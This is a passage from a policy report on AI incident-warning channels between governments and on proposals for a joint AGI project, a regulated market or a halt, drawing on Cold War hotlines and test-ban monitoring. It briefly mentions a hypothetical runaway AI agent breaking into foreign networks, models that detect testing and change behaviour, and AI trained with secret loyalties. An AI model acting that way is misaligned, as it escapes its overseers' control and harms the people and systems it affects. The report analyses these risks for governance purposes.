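Beijing may suspect that the warning is a cover story for a deliberate attack. The Americans can make the warning more credible with evidence that China can check, such as the internet addresses the agent used, which should match the power company's own records. Without such evidence, a state that attacked a rival on purpose could use the channel to blame a runaway model.

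### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed on a channel for AI warnings in September 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed it to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. The two sides kept chip export controls out of the proposal. President Xi Jinping began a state visit to Washington three days later, and both governments announced the agreement when the visit ended.

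*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the White House's wording on the channel. The Chinese wording appears in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

| Point | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits | "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits |
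| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warnings | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral communication channel for "AI incidents" |

The Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that both leaders had agreed on the term, but the Chinese text doesn't use it. The difference is probably just branding, but it would matter if an official gave "super intelligence" its usual meaning of AI far more capable than humans, because an accident with an ordinary model might then fall outside the agreement.

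Each government's text has one sentence on the channel. Neither defines an incident, names the offices at each end, requires anyone to staff them at night or sets a time limit for a warning or a reply. Bessent later spoke of swift notice of "serious" incidents, the closest either side has come to saying publicly what would trigger a warning. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that one side could misread a technical failure as an attack without shared criteria for giving notice and a common idea of how to respond.

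The agreement is separate from one in which the two armed forces promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". An AI accident could involve both agreements. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese naval base, the civilian office might receive the American warning while the navy was already preparing a response.

There was little visible progress in November. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described plans to share methods for testing models and again promised a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes found that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, what threshold would trigger an alert or what should follow one. The governments had not announced a separate date for the November exchange either.

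Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks, but Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) doesn't mention the incident channel. Trump told NBC that both sides favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The next day Bessent announced a different result, that humans should take part in any decision to launch a major military action (reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The two presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

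Keeping chips out of the talks seems to have helped. The United States tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the leaders still met and discussed AI. But distrust could limit what the governments exchange. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom EconoTimes also cites, suggested starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

### Alerts under the Paris Call

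On 9 November 2026, at a meeting that President Macron hosted, a larger group promised to share alerts. According to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026), Macron said participants had backed faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as signatories. By the next day, the list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also included Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but no longer included the Japanese company Sakana AI, for a total of nine governments and nine companies.

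OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. OpenAI could therefore alert the Dutch government directly about one of its models, but the Dutch could not count on the American government to confirm the alert.

The declaration calls rapid alert systems "essential" and says they should build on existing arrangements, including those for cyberattacks. Its signatories see value in classifying incidents the same way and in sharing news of serious cyber incidents, incidents in which developers struggle to control an AI, and early signs of serious harm. Companies could send this news to governments, and governments or companies could exchange it among themselves. The signatories agreed to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" and what it might cover, but not to create one. The declaration specifies no deadlines, addresses or duty officers.

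Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the declaration lacks teeth. That is a fair description of the alerts, but the governments also made a more specific promise to give whistleblowers secure and confidential channels. These could help with the first step of a warning, when an engineer wants to report a problem that the company's managers would rather keep quiet.

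### The Washington-Moscow hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode a long letter from Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. The Soviet ambassador in Washington sent his urgent telegrams through Western Union, which collected them by bicycle. Khrushchev had his final offer read out on Radio Moscow because that was faster than sending it through diplomatic channels.

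The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement for a direct link in June 1963 and opened it on 30 August. It used teleprinters instead of telephones, because leaders might speak too hastily on the telephone and an interpreter might mishear them. Each side wrote in its own language and the receiver translated. The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a radio link through Tangier served as a backup.

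Authentication relied on paper tapes of random characters, which scrambled each message and were used only once. Each country prepared the tapes for its own messages and had its embassy deliver copies to the other side, so neither had to reveal its secret codes. Operators also tested the line every hour, the Americans on even hours and the Soviets on odd ones, often with passages from literature. These tests would reveal a broken line or a sleeping operator within a couple of hours, rather than during a crisis.

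The hotline's first major use came in June 1967, during the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent the first message, and the Americans discovered that the line ended at the Pentagon and had to extend it to the White House. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson told Kosygin that American aircraft were taking off to help the ship, so that the Soviets would not think the United States was joining the war. Kosygin replied that he had passed this on to Egypt. An AI channel should similarly let one side explain an alarming event before the other can misread it.

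Two days later Kosygin used the same line to threaten military action unless Israel stopped its advance, and Johnson moved ships closer to Syria. The leaders exchanged about 20 messages in 1967, and the fighting ended without a clash between their countries. It is hard to say how much the hotline helped, because both leaders also wanted to avoid a war with each other. In December 1979 President Carter used the line to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev answered that the Afghan government had invited the troops, which Carter considered a lie.

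The cable was fragile. A Danish bulldozer cut it near Copenhagen, and a farmer ploughed it up in Finland. In September 1971 the two governments agreed to replace it with two satellite circuits. The Americans provided one through Intelsat, and the Soviets the other through their Molniya satellites. Each country built ground stations for both systems. The new link opened in January 1978, and the cable stayed in place as a backup.

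The redesigned Washington-Moscow hotline used two satellite systems, so a technical fault in one would not cut the line, and neither government had to rely entirely on equipment the other controlled. Moscow had stayed out of Intelsat, which ran one of the systems, but was willing to use its satellites for the hotline. The redesign could not stop either side from ignoring a message. An American-Chinese AI channel could copy the design by using one network from each country and sending every warning in full over both.

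### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

Because the hotline was for heads of government, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to open two offices for routine messages, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. They began work in April 1988, the American one in the State Department and the Soviet one in the Ministry of Defence. Both are staffed day and night.

Most of the centres' messages are notices that treaties require. Under a 1988 agreement, for instance, each country gives at least 24 hours' notice before it launches a long-range ballistic missile, including the planned date, launch area and expected impact area. The centres use standard formats so that a duty officer can translate a notice quickly and see if something is missing. Under New START, a 2010 treaty on nuclear weapons, the two countries exchanged more than 25,000 notices.

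This settles in advance several questions that the American-Chinese channel leaves open. The treaties define what each side must report and when, and the staff know their counterparts' procedures because they use them every day. AI has few events of this kind to report so far, but governments could create some, for instance by giving notice before large tests in which AI agents attack computer networks. This would also give the duty officers regular practice.

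The centres have kept working through bad relations because their use is routine. Russia suspended New START in February 2023 and stopped sending the notices the treaty required, but it continued to announce long-range missile launches under the 1988 agreement. In November 2024 it fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro and warned the Americans through the centres about half an hour beforehand. A radar operator who sees such a missile rise can't tell whether it carries a nuclear warhead, so even half an hour's notice was valuable.

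In 2013 the two governments agreed to use the centres for warnings about cyber incidents as well, but this has been less successful. In October 2016 the Obama administration sent a message over the centres' link about Russian interference in the American election, and Moscow's reply was reportedly noncommittal. The staff delivered the message, but the government receiving it was the suspected attacker and had no reason to admit anything.

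### How the test ban network shares sensor data

A warning reaches other governments only if someone chooses to send it. In April 1986 the Soviet Union told its neighbours nothing about the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant for two days, until instruments at a Swedish power station detected the radiation. Monitoring data can reveal an event without the responsible government's help. The largest shared system of this kind monitors for nuclear explosions.

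The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has not entered into force because several states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. The treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, built the monitoring system anyway. About nine tenths of the planned 321 stations and 16 laboratories are working. Seismic stations record vibrations in the ground, hydroacoustic stations detect sound in the oceans, infrasound stations detect very low-frequency sound in the air, and radionuclide stations collect radioactive particles and gases.

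The data take the same route every day, whether or not anything has happened:

1. The main seismic stations send measurements continuously, with a digital signature that shows whether anyone has altered them.
2. Satellite and land links carry the measurements to the International Data Centre in Vienna.
3. Computers there combine signals from several stations to estimate where and when an event took place. The first automatic list follows within about two hours, and analysts correct it later.
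4. Any state that has signed the treaty can receive both the raw data and the results. There are 187 of them.

National institutions, such as geological agencies and universities, usually run the stations in their own countries. The CTBTO sets the technical standards, runs the data centre and hires a private company to operate the satellite links. Member states pay roughly $130 million a year for all this. The data centre reports that the ground shook at a certain place, and each government decides for itself whether the cause was a nuclear test. This makes the organisation easier to accept for states that would never let a foreign official judge them.

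When North Korea tested a bomb in September 2017, more than 100 stations recorded it. A small country with no spy satellites had the same measurements as the United States and could check American statements against them.

The host state can still switch a station off. After a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site in August 2019, two Russian radionuclide stations stopped sending data, and two more stopped within days. Russia described its contributions as voluntary. The gap in the data drew attention to the accident, and the stations later resumed transmission.

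A monitoring network for AI would be much weaker than the one for nuclear tests, because stations abroad can detect the vibrations from a nuclear test but not the calculations in a data centre. Foreign satellites can spot a large site but can't show what its machines are training. That information would have to come from meters inside the building or, once engineers have developed them, from monitors on the chips. If a host country switched off the only meter at a site, no station in another country could supply the missing data. A treaty could treat missing data as grounds for an inspection, so that a host would gain little by cutting the connection.

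Other parts of the design would work well for AI. A shared centre could collect signed readings of electricity use from declared data centres and send them to every member at the same time. No member would have to rely on American summaries, and the centre could leave accusations to governments. Companies would probably object that the readings reveal when they are training a new model. Members could address this by delaying the data by a few weeks, but the readings would then arrive too late to serve as a warning.

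### CATALINK

The older hotlines connect two countries each. Connecting all nine nuclear-armed states to one another this way would take 36 lines. CATALINK is a proposal for one network that all nine could use. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, launched it in 2019 to supplement existing lines, according to Steins's (2025) summary of a workshop on its technology.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *The CATALINK Brief* describes a messaging system with three parts. An official would type a short text on the Puck, a simple device that does nothing else. The Broker would then choose a route based on which networks were working, how dangerous the situation was and the type of message. One route would be the ROCCS, a mesh network that is always on and uses several radio frequencies. In a mesh, each station can pass a message to several neighbours, so the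 message can travel around a broken station. The text should arrive within minutes.

Suppose a message can take three routes, each with a 10% chance of being down. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. But in a war, one jammer or nuclear explosion could disable several routes at once, so the designers want different frequencies and stations that are far apart. Participants in Steins's workshop also suggested satellite links in case ground equipment is damaged.

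A government that buys its hotline from a rival has to worry about hidden microphones and deliberate flaws. CATALINK's designers want to publish all the code and hardware designs, so that each state can inspect them and build its own devices from suppliers it trusts. They keep the programs very short and want mathematical proofs that the system follows its design. Such a proof can't show that the design covers every danger, and a state could still make mistakes building its device. Devices built by different states also have to work together, which the workshop identified as a difficulty.

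So far the project has published prototype code. The mesh network was still at the design stage in May 2025, and the brief lists further technical work and a coalition of governments as next steps. The project's named backers are the foreign ministries of Switzerland and Germany, and neither country has nuclear weapons. The workshop advised the institute to bring in Russian and Chinese engineers. Without them, Russia and China would have little reason to trust the network, even with open designs.

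An AI channel could borrow the open designs and the wide membership. A runaway program may spread through thirty countries in an afternoon, and a two-country line would leave most of them uninformed. But a device for short texts between presidents would suit AI warnings poorly, because technicians need files that help them recognise the program. The natural users would be national cybersecurity agencies, with a simple text line for national leaders if the technicians' exchange failed to ease tensions.

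### When nobody answers

Beijing has often left American calls unanswered, which is the best reason to doubt that an American-Chinese AI channel would work. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, Chinese officials did not take the American ambassador's calls for hours. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between defence ministers and China declined. North Korea also stopped answering South Korea's daily calls in April 2023.

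Officials in these cases stayed silent either because they had no authority to speak before their leaders had chosen a position or as a way to show anger, not because a line was broken. Permanent staff and a rule that lets them confirm receipt without approval from above would help with the first problem, but satellite and mesh networks can't prevent deliberate silence.

Other rivals have answered such calls. India and Pakistan were firing missiles at each other in May 2025 when their heads of military operations spoke by telephone and agreed to stop. This example doesn't show how often such calls succeed, and the public record is probably biased towards dramatic cases, because routine exchanges that prevent a crisis rarely make the news.

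An AI warning can also be useful without a reply. In 2001 the Americans wanted China to return a plane's crew, and in 2023 they wanted a conversation. In the power company example, they would be offering information that Chinese engineers need, and China could act on it while refusing to speak to the United States. The lack of a reply would still be a problem if the Americans needed help, for instance to find out which other machines the agent had reached.

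A government has less incentive to give warning when the failure is its own. If a Chinese model or a secret American one caused an accident, officials might hope to fix the problem before anyone noticed, as Soviet authorities did at Chernobyl. In September 1986, governments responded to Chernobyl with a treaty requiring early notice of nuclear accidents that could harm other countries. A similar treaty for AI would need to state clearly when notice is required, such as whenever an AI enters a foreign computer system without permission and its developer can't confirm within an hour that it has stopped.

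The two sides could also agree on what happens if a warning goes unanswered. The sender might repeat it through the military line after 30 minutes, then give it directly to the companies at risk after two hours. The power company's engineers would then get the information even if their government refused to answer.

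## Effects on racing, safety and concentration of power

A crisis channel helps governments respond to an AI accident, but it doesn't change how companies build AI. A joint project could change that by putting the most advanced training under one organisation. Nobody has run such a project for AI, so the case for it is a series of causal claims, most of which depend on the previous one.

### The argument for one dominant project

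In a plan written for Forethought, MacAskill wants the project to have at least a short monopoly on developing AGI. Without a close rival, its developers could slow down or stop for a few months when AI became dangerous. They could also protect the model weights more easily and work on AI's less dangerous uses first. This argument depends on five premises.

| Premise | What would make it false |
|---|---|
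| Fewer developers compete, because members stop frontier training elsewhere | Teams inside the project race each other, or outsiders ignore the limit |
| Pooled money and chips give the project a larger lead | China pools its own resources, or committees slow the project down |
| The project uses its lead to slow down at dangerous moments | Its founders joined to beat China and see a pause as losing |
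| The extra months make AI safer | The problem takes decades, or nobody can trust the AI that helps to solve it |
| The project advances safer uses first | Dangerous abilities come with the useful ones |

Epoch AI estimates that the five leading American laboratories together used the equivalent of 6.1 million H100s in December 2025, about 3.6 times as much as OpenAI alone. Merging them might therefore give a lead of roughly that ratio. MacAskill wants training runs 3 or 10 times larger than would otherwise happen, and a merger could supply the smaller increase but not the larger one.

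If a rival's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and its training methods become three times as efficient each year, its training runs improve 7.5-fold a year. It would then make up a threefold advantage in ln 3 / ln 7.5 = 0.55 years, or six and a half months, and a tenfold advantage in about 14 months. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, guess that the United States could pause for about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Making American training runs three times as large might therefore double that lead, if China did not respond.

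### Reaching AGI sooner to go slower later

Larger training runs would also bring AGI forward. Suppose an American company would reach AGI in July 2031 and a Chinese one in January 2032. If the joint project reached AGI in January 2031 and the Chinese date stayed the same, the lead would double to a year. Safety researchers would then have six more months to work between the first AGI and the Chinese one, but six fewer months before the first.

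MacAskill accepts this tradeoff. In a footnote to the Forethought plan, he argues that far more safety work will get done once AI can do research. Even if the first such AIs don't fully share their developers' goals, he thinks people could control or pay them, as long as they are only about as capable as humans.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute consider this a gamble, because the first AGIs may not be able to solve the problem quickly and more capable ones would be more dangerous to rely on. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that today's models can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour. This is some evidence for caution, since it makes good test results weaker proof that an AI doing research is trustworthy. But nobody has evidence about AGI itself,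 so both sides are extrapolating.

In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps gives a different reason to develop AGI quickly. She thinks much of the danger comes from the long period of uncertainty before AGI, when governments may misjudge each other. Her argument applies whoever builds AGI, so it gives no particular support to a joint project. In the same collection, Brundage warns that rapid development is already making companies cut corners.

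A long lead is useful only if the project uses it to slow down. Under MacAskill's voting rules, the United States could make most decisions alone, apparently including whether to pause a training run. A president who had joined the project to beat China might find a pause hard to defend. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the project's board set limits in advance on what AI researchers may do, and that oversight increase as they speed up the work. Such limits would make a pause the expected outcome, though the board could still relax them.

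### Power in one place

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, makes the fullest case against a single project. Their best guess is that merging all Western AGI development would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but they stress that they are very uncertain.

Rival companies have the expertise and the motive to expose each other's misconduct. They also have to sell their best models to stay in business, which spreads the benefits, whereas a monopoly could keep its best models for itself. A monopoly's leaders could also more easily train an AI with a secret loyalty to one person, because few outside experts would be able to detect it. A coup is also easier when there are fewer independent centres of power.

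MacAskill replies that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become a dictatorship than any one of them, because each government would fear the others and insist on checks, and because few democratic leaders want to be dictators. Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join a project. This is weak evidence for the coalition, because the survey measures citizens' stated views rather than what a government would do if it could dominate the world.

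A coalition also removes some outside checks. Threats of war or of withholding chipmaking equipment might force a single government to share AGI. They would work less well against a consortium that contained the whole chip supply chain, so its members would have to restrain each other.

MacAskill shares some of these worries. His main doubts are that the project would be unusual, could make poor and bureaucratic decisions, and would concentrate power more than well-regulated companies would. He has since become more hesitant because he now thinks it is more likely that AI will improve itself only moderately fast and that ordinary commercial incentives will make it safe.

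### Leaks, delays and excluded states

It is unclear whether a merger would protect secrets. Suppose that three companies each have 2,000 employees who could leak a model, and each employee has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in a year. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.9999^6000, or 45%, and it stays the same if the companies merge and keep everyone. The merged project would lower that chance only if it gave fewer people access or vetted them better. Eight more governments would probably add people, and one outstanding model would attract more determined spies than three ordinary ones. However, the project could afford better security than any one company.

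Joint decisions also take time. MacAskill would address this by leaving most of them to the United States. That would probably make the project faster, but it would weaken the protection against American dominance that is one of his main reasons for a joint project.

China's reaction matters more than either problem. Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race to superintelligence: the United States could lose it, it could start a war, or humans could lose control of AI. They doubt that China is racing now, because neither its public statements nor its behaviour suggests it. This is only moderate evidence, since a secret programme could look the same from outside. If they are right, though, an American-led monopoly intended to win a race with China could provoke China to start racing.

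They also criticise the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 argument that a healthy lead makes AI safer. The argument assumes that China would let the United States reach superintelligence first, and that Washington would then use its lead to work on safety. War seems unlikely while AI looks harmless, since both countries have nuclear weapons, but a government might risk it if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

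MacAskill would offer outsiders a share of the benefits and let China join later. His favourite precedent is Intelsat, which succeeded without the Soviet Union. Rendall and colleagues expect monopoly plans to meet some of the same obstacles as the American proposals of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected. The atomic case is probably the closer analogy if governments see AGI mainly as a weapon, and Intelsat is probably closer if they see it mainly as a business.

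### Which abilities to develop first

A project with a monopoly could choose the order in which AI gains new abilities. In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, MacAskill argues that the most worrying ability is AI research, including chip design. Once AI can do all this work, each generation can quickly build a better one. A small lead could then become decisive, and governments would have little time to react.

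He would therefore narrow the monopoly. The project would control only very large training runs aimed at AI that could automate AI research or create dangers such as engineered pathogens. Companies could train other large models, perhaps with a permit. Inspectors could test the models during training or work inside the companies, which is practical because few companies can afford such runs.

Governments would meanwhile pay for abilities that help people cope with rapid change:

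- forecasting, including which AI abilities will come next
- analysing policies and their likely effects
- reasoning about new ethical problems
- finding agreements that benefit both sides
- teaching officials and the public quickly

They could offer grants and prizes, or promise in advance to buy a model that passes a certain test. For example, they might guarantee $1 billion for the first AI that helps rival negotiators reach agreements they would otherwise miss. The United States would gain if China had that AI too, which isn't true of an AI that designs weapons.

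MacAskill admits that the rules might miss a dangerous ability and that someone might fine-tune a permitted model to do forbidden work. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) notes that he is uncertain whether the approach is feasible. He compares the abilities he wants with superhuman chess and Go. But a chess program can't write software, while a language model that analyses policy often can, so the analogy doesn't show that developers can separate good judgement from skill at AI research.

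### Two alternatives

Governments could instead regulate private companies or, as MIRI proposes, stop the development of more capable AI. The table compares all three arrangements using the same tests.

| Test | Joint project | Regulated companies | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | Less among members, perhaps more with China | Continues within legal limits | Stops if inspections work |
| Time for safety work | As long as the project's lead | As long as regulators require and foreign rivals allow | Possibly decades |
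| Who holds power | One project, led by the United States | Several companies and their governments | The United States and China, each with a veto |
| Secrets | One very valuable target | Several targets | Fewer new models to steal, but foreign inspectors at sensitive sites |
| Decisions | Fast on daily matters, slower on major ones | Fast in companies, slow in legislatures | Slow when the two powers disagree |
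| Excluded states | Might steal the model or threaten war | Might join the race | Face export bans, sanctions and possibly force |

Hadshar and Davidson think regulation could control much of the racing between Western companies. Competition can help safety if companies check each other's models and publish safety research to look responsible. A government could also require strict security at every company. It could make the leading company sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, to stop it from getting too far ahead. But good regulation is difficult, and they list the possibility that it fails among the reasons their best guess could be wrong.

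Regulation could also include a pause, which doesn't require a joint project. In another Forethought proposal, for example, the United States would stop frontier development for one month once AI crossed agreed thresholds and would invite other countries to draft treaties, though a month is very little time to write one.

Some designs fall in between, such as a central project that does only the initial training and safety tests, then shares its models with companies that adapt and sell them. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

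### What a halt would need

MIRI's researchers think the world may need decades to make superintelligence safe, so a lead of a few months would not be enough. Their draft agreement would ban any training run above 10^24 calculations and require approval for runs above 10^22. The ban would start at a thousandth of MacAskill's limit and about 1/940 of the highest estimate for GPT-6 Astra. People could keep using existing models but could not retrain them with more than 10^23 calculations.

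States would share the monitoring and leave most data centres with their owners. Within 120 days, each country would have to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, and place it at a declared site. The system would need

- inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and power and network meters at those sites
- monitoring of chip factories, so that every new chip goes to a declared site
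- slower links between chips, which allow people to use a model but make large-scale training impractical
- a way to switch off chips and confirm that they stay off if inspectors can't verify their use

Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 calculations and two years to perform 10^24, but 24 such groups working together could perform 10^24 in a month. The agreement would forbid them to cooperate, but each group would be small enough to avoid registration. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find sites with 10,000 chips, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that monitoring declared chips can't stop people from developing and using new methods in a secret data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of tracking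 methods, leaves open whether people could also use consumer graphics cards to break an agreement.

Better methods would weaken the limit over time. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, a training run of 10^24 calculations could match GPT-6 Astra after a little over six years. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of up to sixtyfold a year, which would shorten this to about 20 months. MIRI therefore wants to restrict research as well, and to check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. Perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, but interviewing them would achieve little once AI could do it.

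The agreement also has to come before someone trains a dangerous model. The weights of the largest open models fit into about a terabyte, and no one knows how to prove that every copy is gone. Inspectors would then have to monitor how people use AI, even on small groups of chips. Barnett thinks that leaders who refuse inspections can change their minds, but that the world could almost never undo the creation of such a model. He also expects no clear warning before someone creates one.

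A halt would concentrate power too. Washington and Beijing would govern it together, and the authorities would track researchers and private computers. MIRI answers that without a halt, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence. That forecast depends on one developer getting far ahead. The evidence that rivals would accept inspectors is that the United States and the Soviet Union did so under nuclear treaties, despite deep distrust. The precedent is encouraging, but model weights are much easier to copy and hide than missiles. MIRI concedes that the political will for its agreement does not yet exist.

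Rendall and colleagues doubt that a ban on superintelligence could last, because better methods would eventually let people build it on ordinary hardware. They prefer joint safety research, which could go ahead even if governments agreed on nothing else. No country gains if a rival loses control of its AI, so each has a reason to share what it learns. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Unlike those locks, which don't make a bomb more powerful, a method that makes AI follow instructions more reliably can also make it more useful to an army. Governments would therefore have to decide which safety methods they were willing to give a rival.

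## Which governments and companies could build it

A shared data centre or a joint AI project needs money, engineers, chips, and the electricity to run them. It also needs leaders willing to share control. The table compares the possible builders as of early December 2026.

| Builder | Money | Chips and power | Technical staff | Political will |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-led coalition | Ample, but mostly in companies | Most of the world's AI compute | The strongest | Low for shared control |
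| European Union | About €2 billion firm out of €30 billion | American chips, expensive electricity | Good, but behind the leading laboratories | High for European capacity, lower for paying now |
| Middle powers together | Enough in principle, little committed | Less than a fifth of AI compute | Many top researchers, a lot of them working abroad | Many proposals, no founding treaty |
| China and its new organisation | Large in China, not yet set for the organisation | Plenty of electricity, too few advanced chips | Strong | High for an organisation, unclear for sharing compute |
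| United Nations | Very little | None of its own | Few engineers | High in the Secretary-General's office, divided among members |
| Large American companies | More than any government has committed | Most of the world's AI chips | The strongest | Low, unless they gain customers or protection |

### A coalition led by the United States

Abecassis and colleagues expected American companies to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and spending has risen since. In February 2026 Amazon alone announced plans to spend about $200 billion that year, mostly on its cloud business. MacAskill's project would need about $578 billion from the United States, less than American companies would spend in two years at the 2025 rate. But that money belongs to the companies, so the government would have to get funding from Congress or persuade investors to pay for a project they would not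 control.

Chips and staff would be the easiest things to obtain. The United States already has most AI compute. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would bring much of the chipmaking industry. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already employ the engineers needed.

President Trump is the main obstacle. At talks in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Bloomberg reported that Trump told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation", although he also said that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management. In February, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already told a summit in New Delhi that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

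The United States could oppose global rules and still lead a joint project with a few allies, much as it led Intelsat, without accepting an outside regulator. Under its current programmes, however, allies are customers and suppliers. An executive order of July 2025, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, created a programme under which groups of American companies offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, cloud services, models, security and applications. The government can help with loans and guarantees. In December 2025 the United States started Pax Silica, a partnership to secure supplies of minerals, chips and other things that AI needs. Japan, South Korea, Britain and Australia were among the first to sign.

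A country that buys an American package gets modern AI quickly and doesn't have to pay for the research separately. But it gets no vote on how the models develop, and the American government could order the supplier to withdraw them, as it did with Fable 5. This arrangement suits Washington better than MacAskill's proposal because the United States keeps the income and the ability to cut off supply, and no ally gets a veto. An American president would have little reason to share control unless the allies offered something more or threatened to withhold something.

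### The EU's seven gigafactories

The EU has gone further than anyone else towards paying for shared compute. On 30 July 2026 it invited bids for up to seven AI gigafactories, at a total cost of about €30 billion. Governments would provide €10 billion, and the European Commission hopes private investors will add the other €20 billion, according to McNeil (2026), *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*.

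Four of the EU's seven planned AI gigafactories would have at least 75,000 advanced chips each, and the other three would have at least 100,000 each, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). That is at least 600,000 chips, which at $30,000 each would cost $18 billion, more than half of the €30 billion budget. Much of that money would leave Europe, because the chips would still be American, as Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*.

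Only about €2 billion of the €10 billion that governments promised is reasonably certain. Open Future reports that only about €1 billion of EU money is firm, and the EU expects member states to match it. The rest depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028 and has not yet been agreed by member states.

The public money will mostly buy computing time. According to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), consortia led by industry will build and run the sites, while EuroHPC and the participating states will jointly buy access as an "anchor customer". A guaranteed customer makes it easier for a consortium to borrow the rest of the money. Governments will have a contract for part of each machine's capacity, whereas EuroHPC owns its most powerful supercomputers outright.

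Eighteen EU member states have signed an agreement to buy this computing time together, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*. *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* (Haeck, 2026) lists Germany, Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain as backing plans for the largest sites. The EU plans three sites of that size, so some of the five countries that want to host one will have to share or go without.

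In October the Commission moved the deadline for companies to bid from 12 November to 3 December because it had received no offers, as Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported. Bidders for large contracts often wait until the last days, so the lack of offers was not necessarily a sign of failure.

On 5 November the organisers again extended the deadline for one of the tender's two lots, to 4 February 2027. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that member states needed more time to finish their budget procedures and commit the money. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) then reported a further extension to 30 December, presumably for the other lot, because the first already had until February. The extension to February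 is the more worrying one, because the governments that needed it had promised to be the customers.

EuroHPC expects the sites to open within 18 months of the selection in early 2027. Even without more delays, most of them would start in the second half of 2028.

The price of electricity is a bigger problem than the amount needed. If 72 chips need 100 kilowatts, the computers at all seven sites would draw at least 830 megawatts, while those at Colossus 2 alone draw 1,246 megawatts. But power in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States or China, according to a Commission report that McNeil cites. A gigafactory that set its prices to cover its full costs would struggle to compete with American cloud companies, which already hold the top five places in the European market.

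Europe also has fewer engineers who have trained the largest models. The French company Mistral runs one of the EU's largest AI data centres and builds its own models, but McNeil notes that it has not kept pace with OpenAI or the Chinese company DeepSeek.

### IRIS², the EU's satellite network

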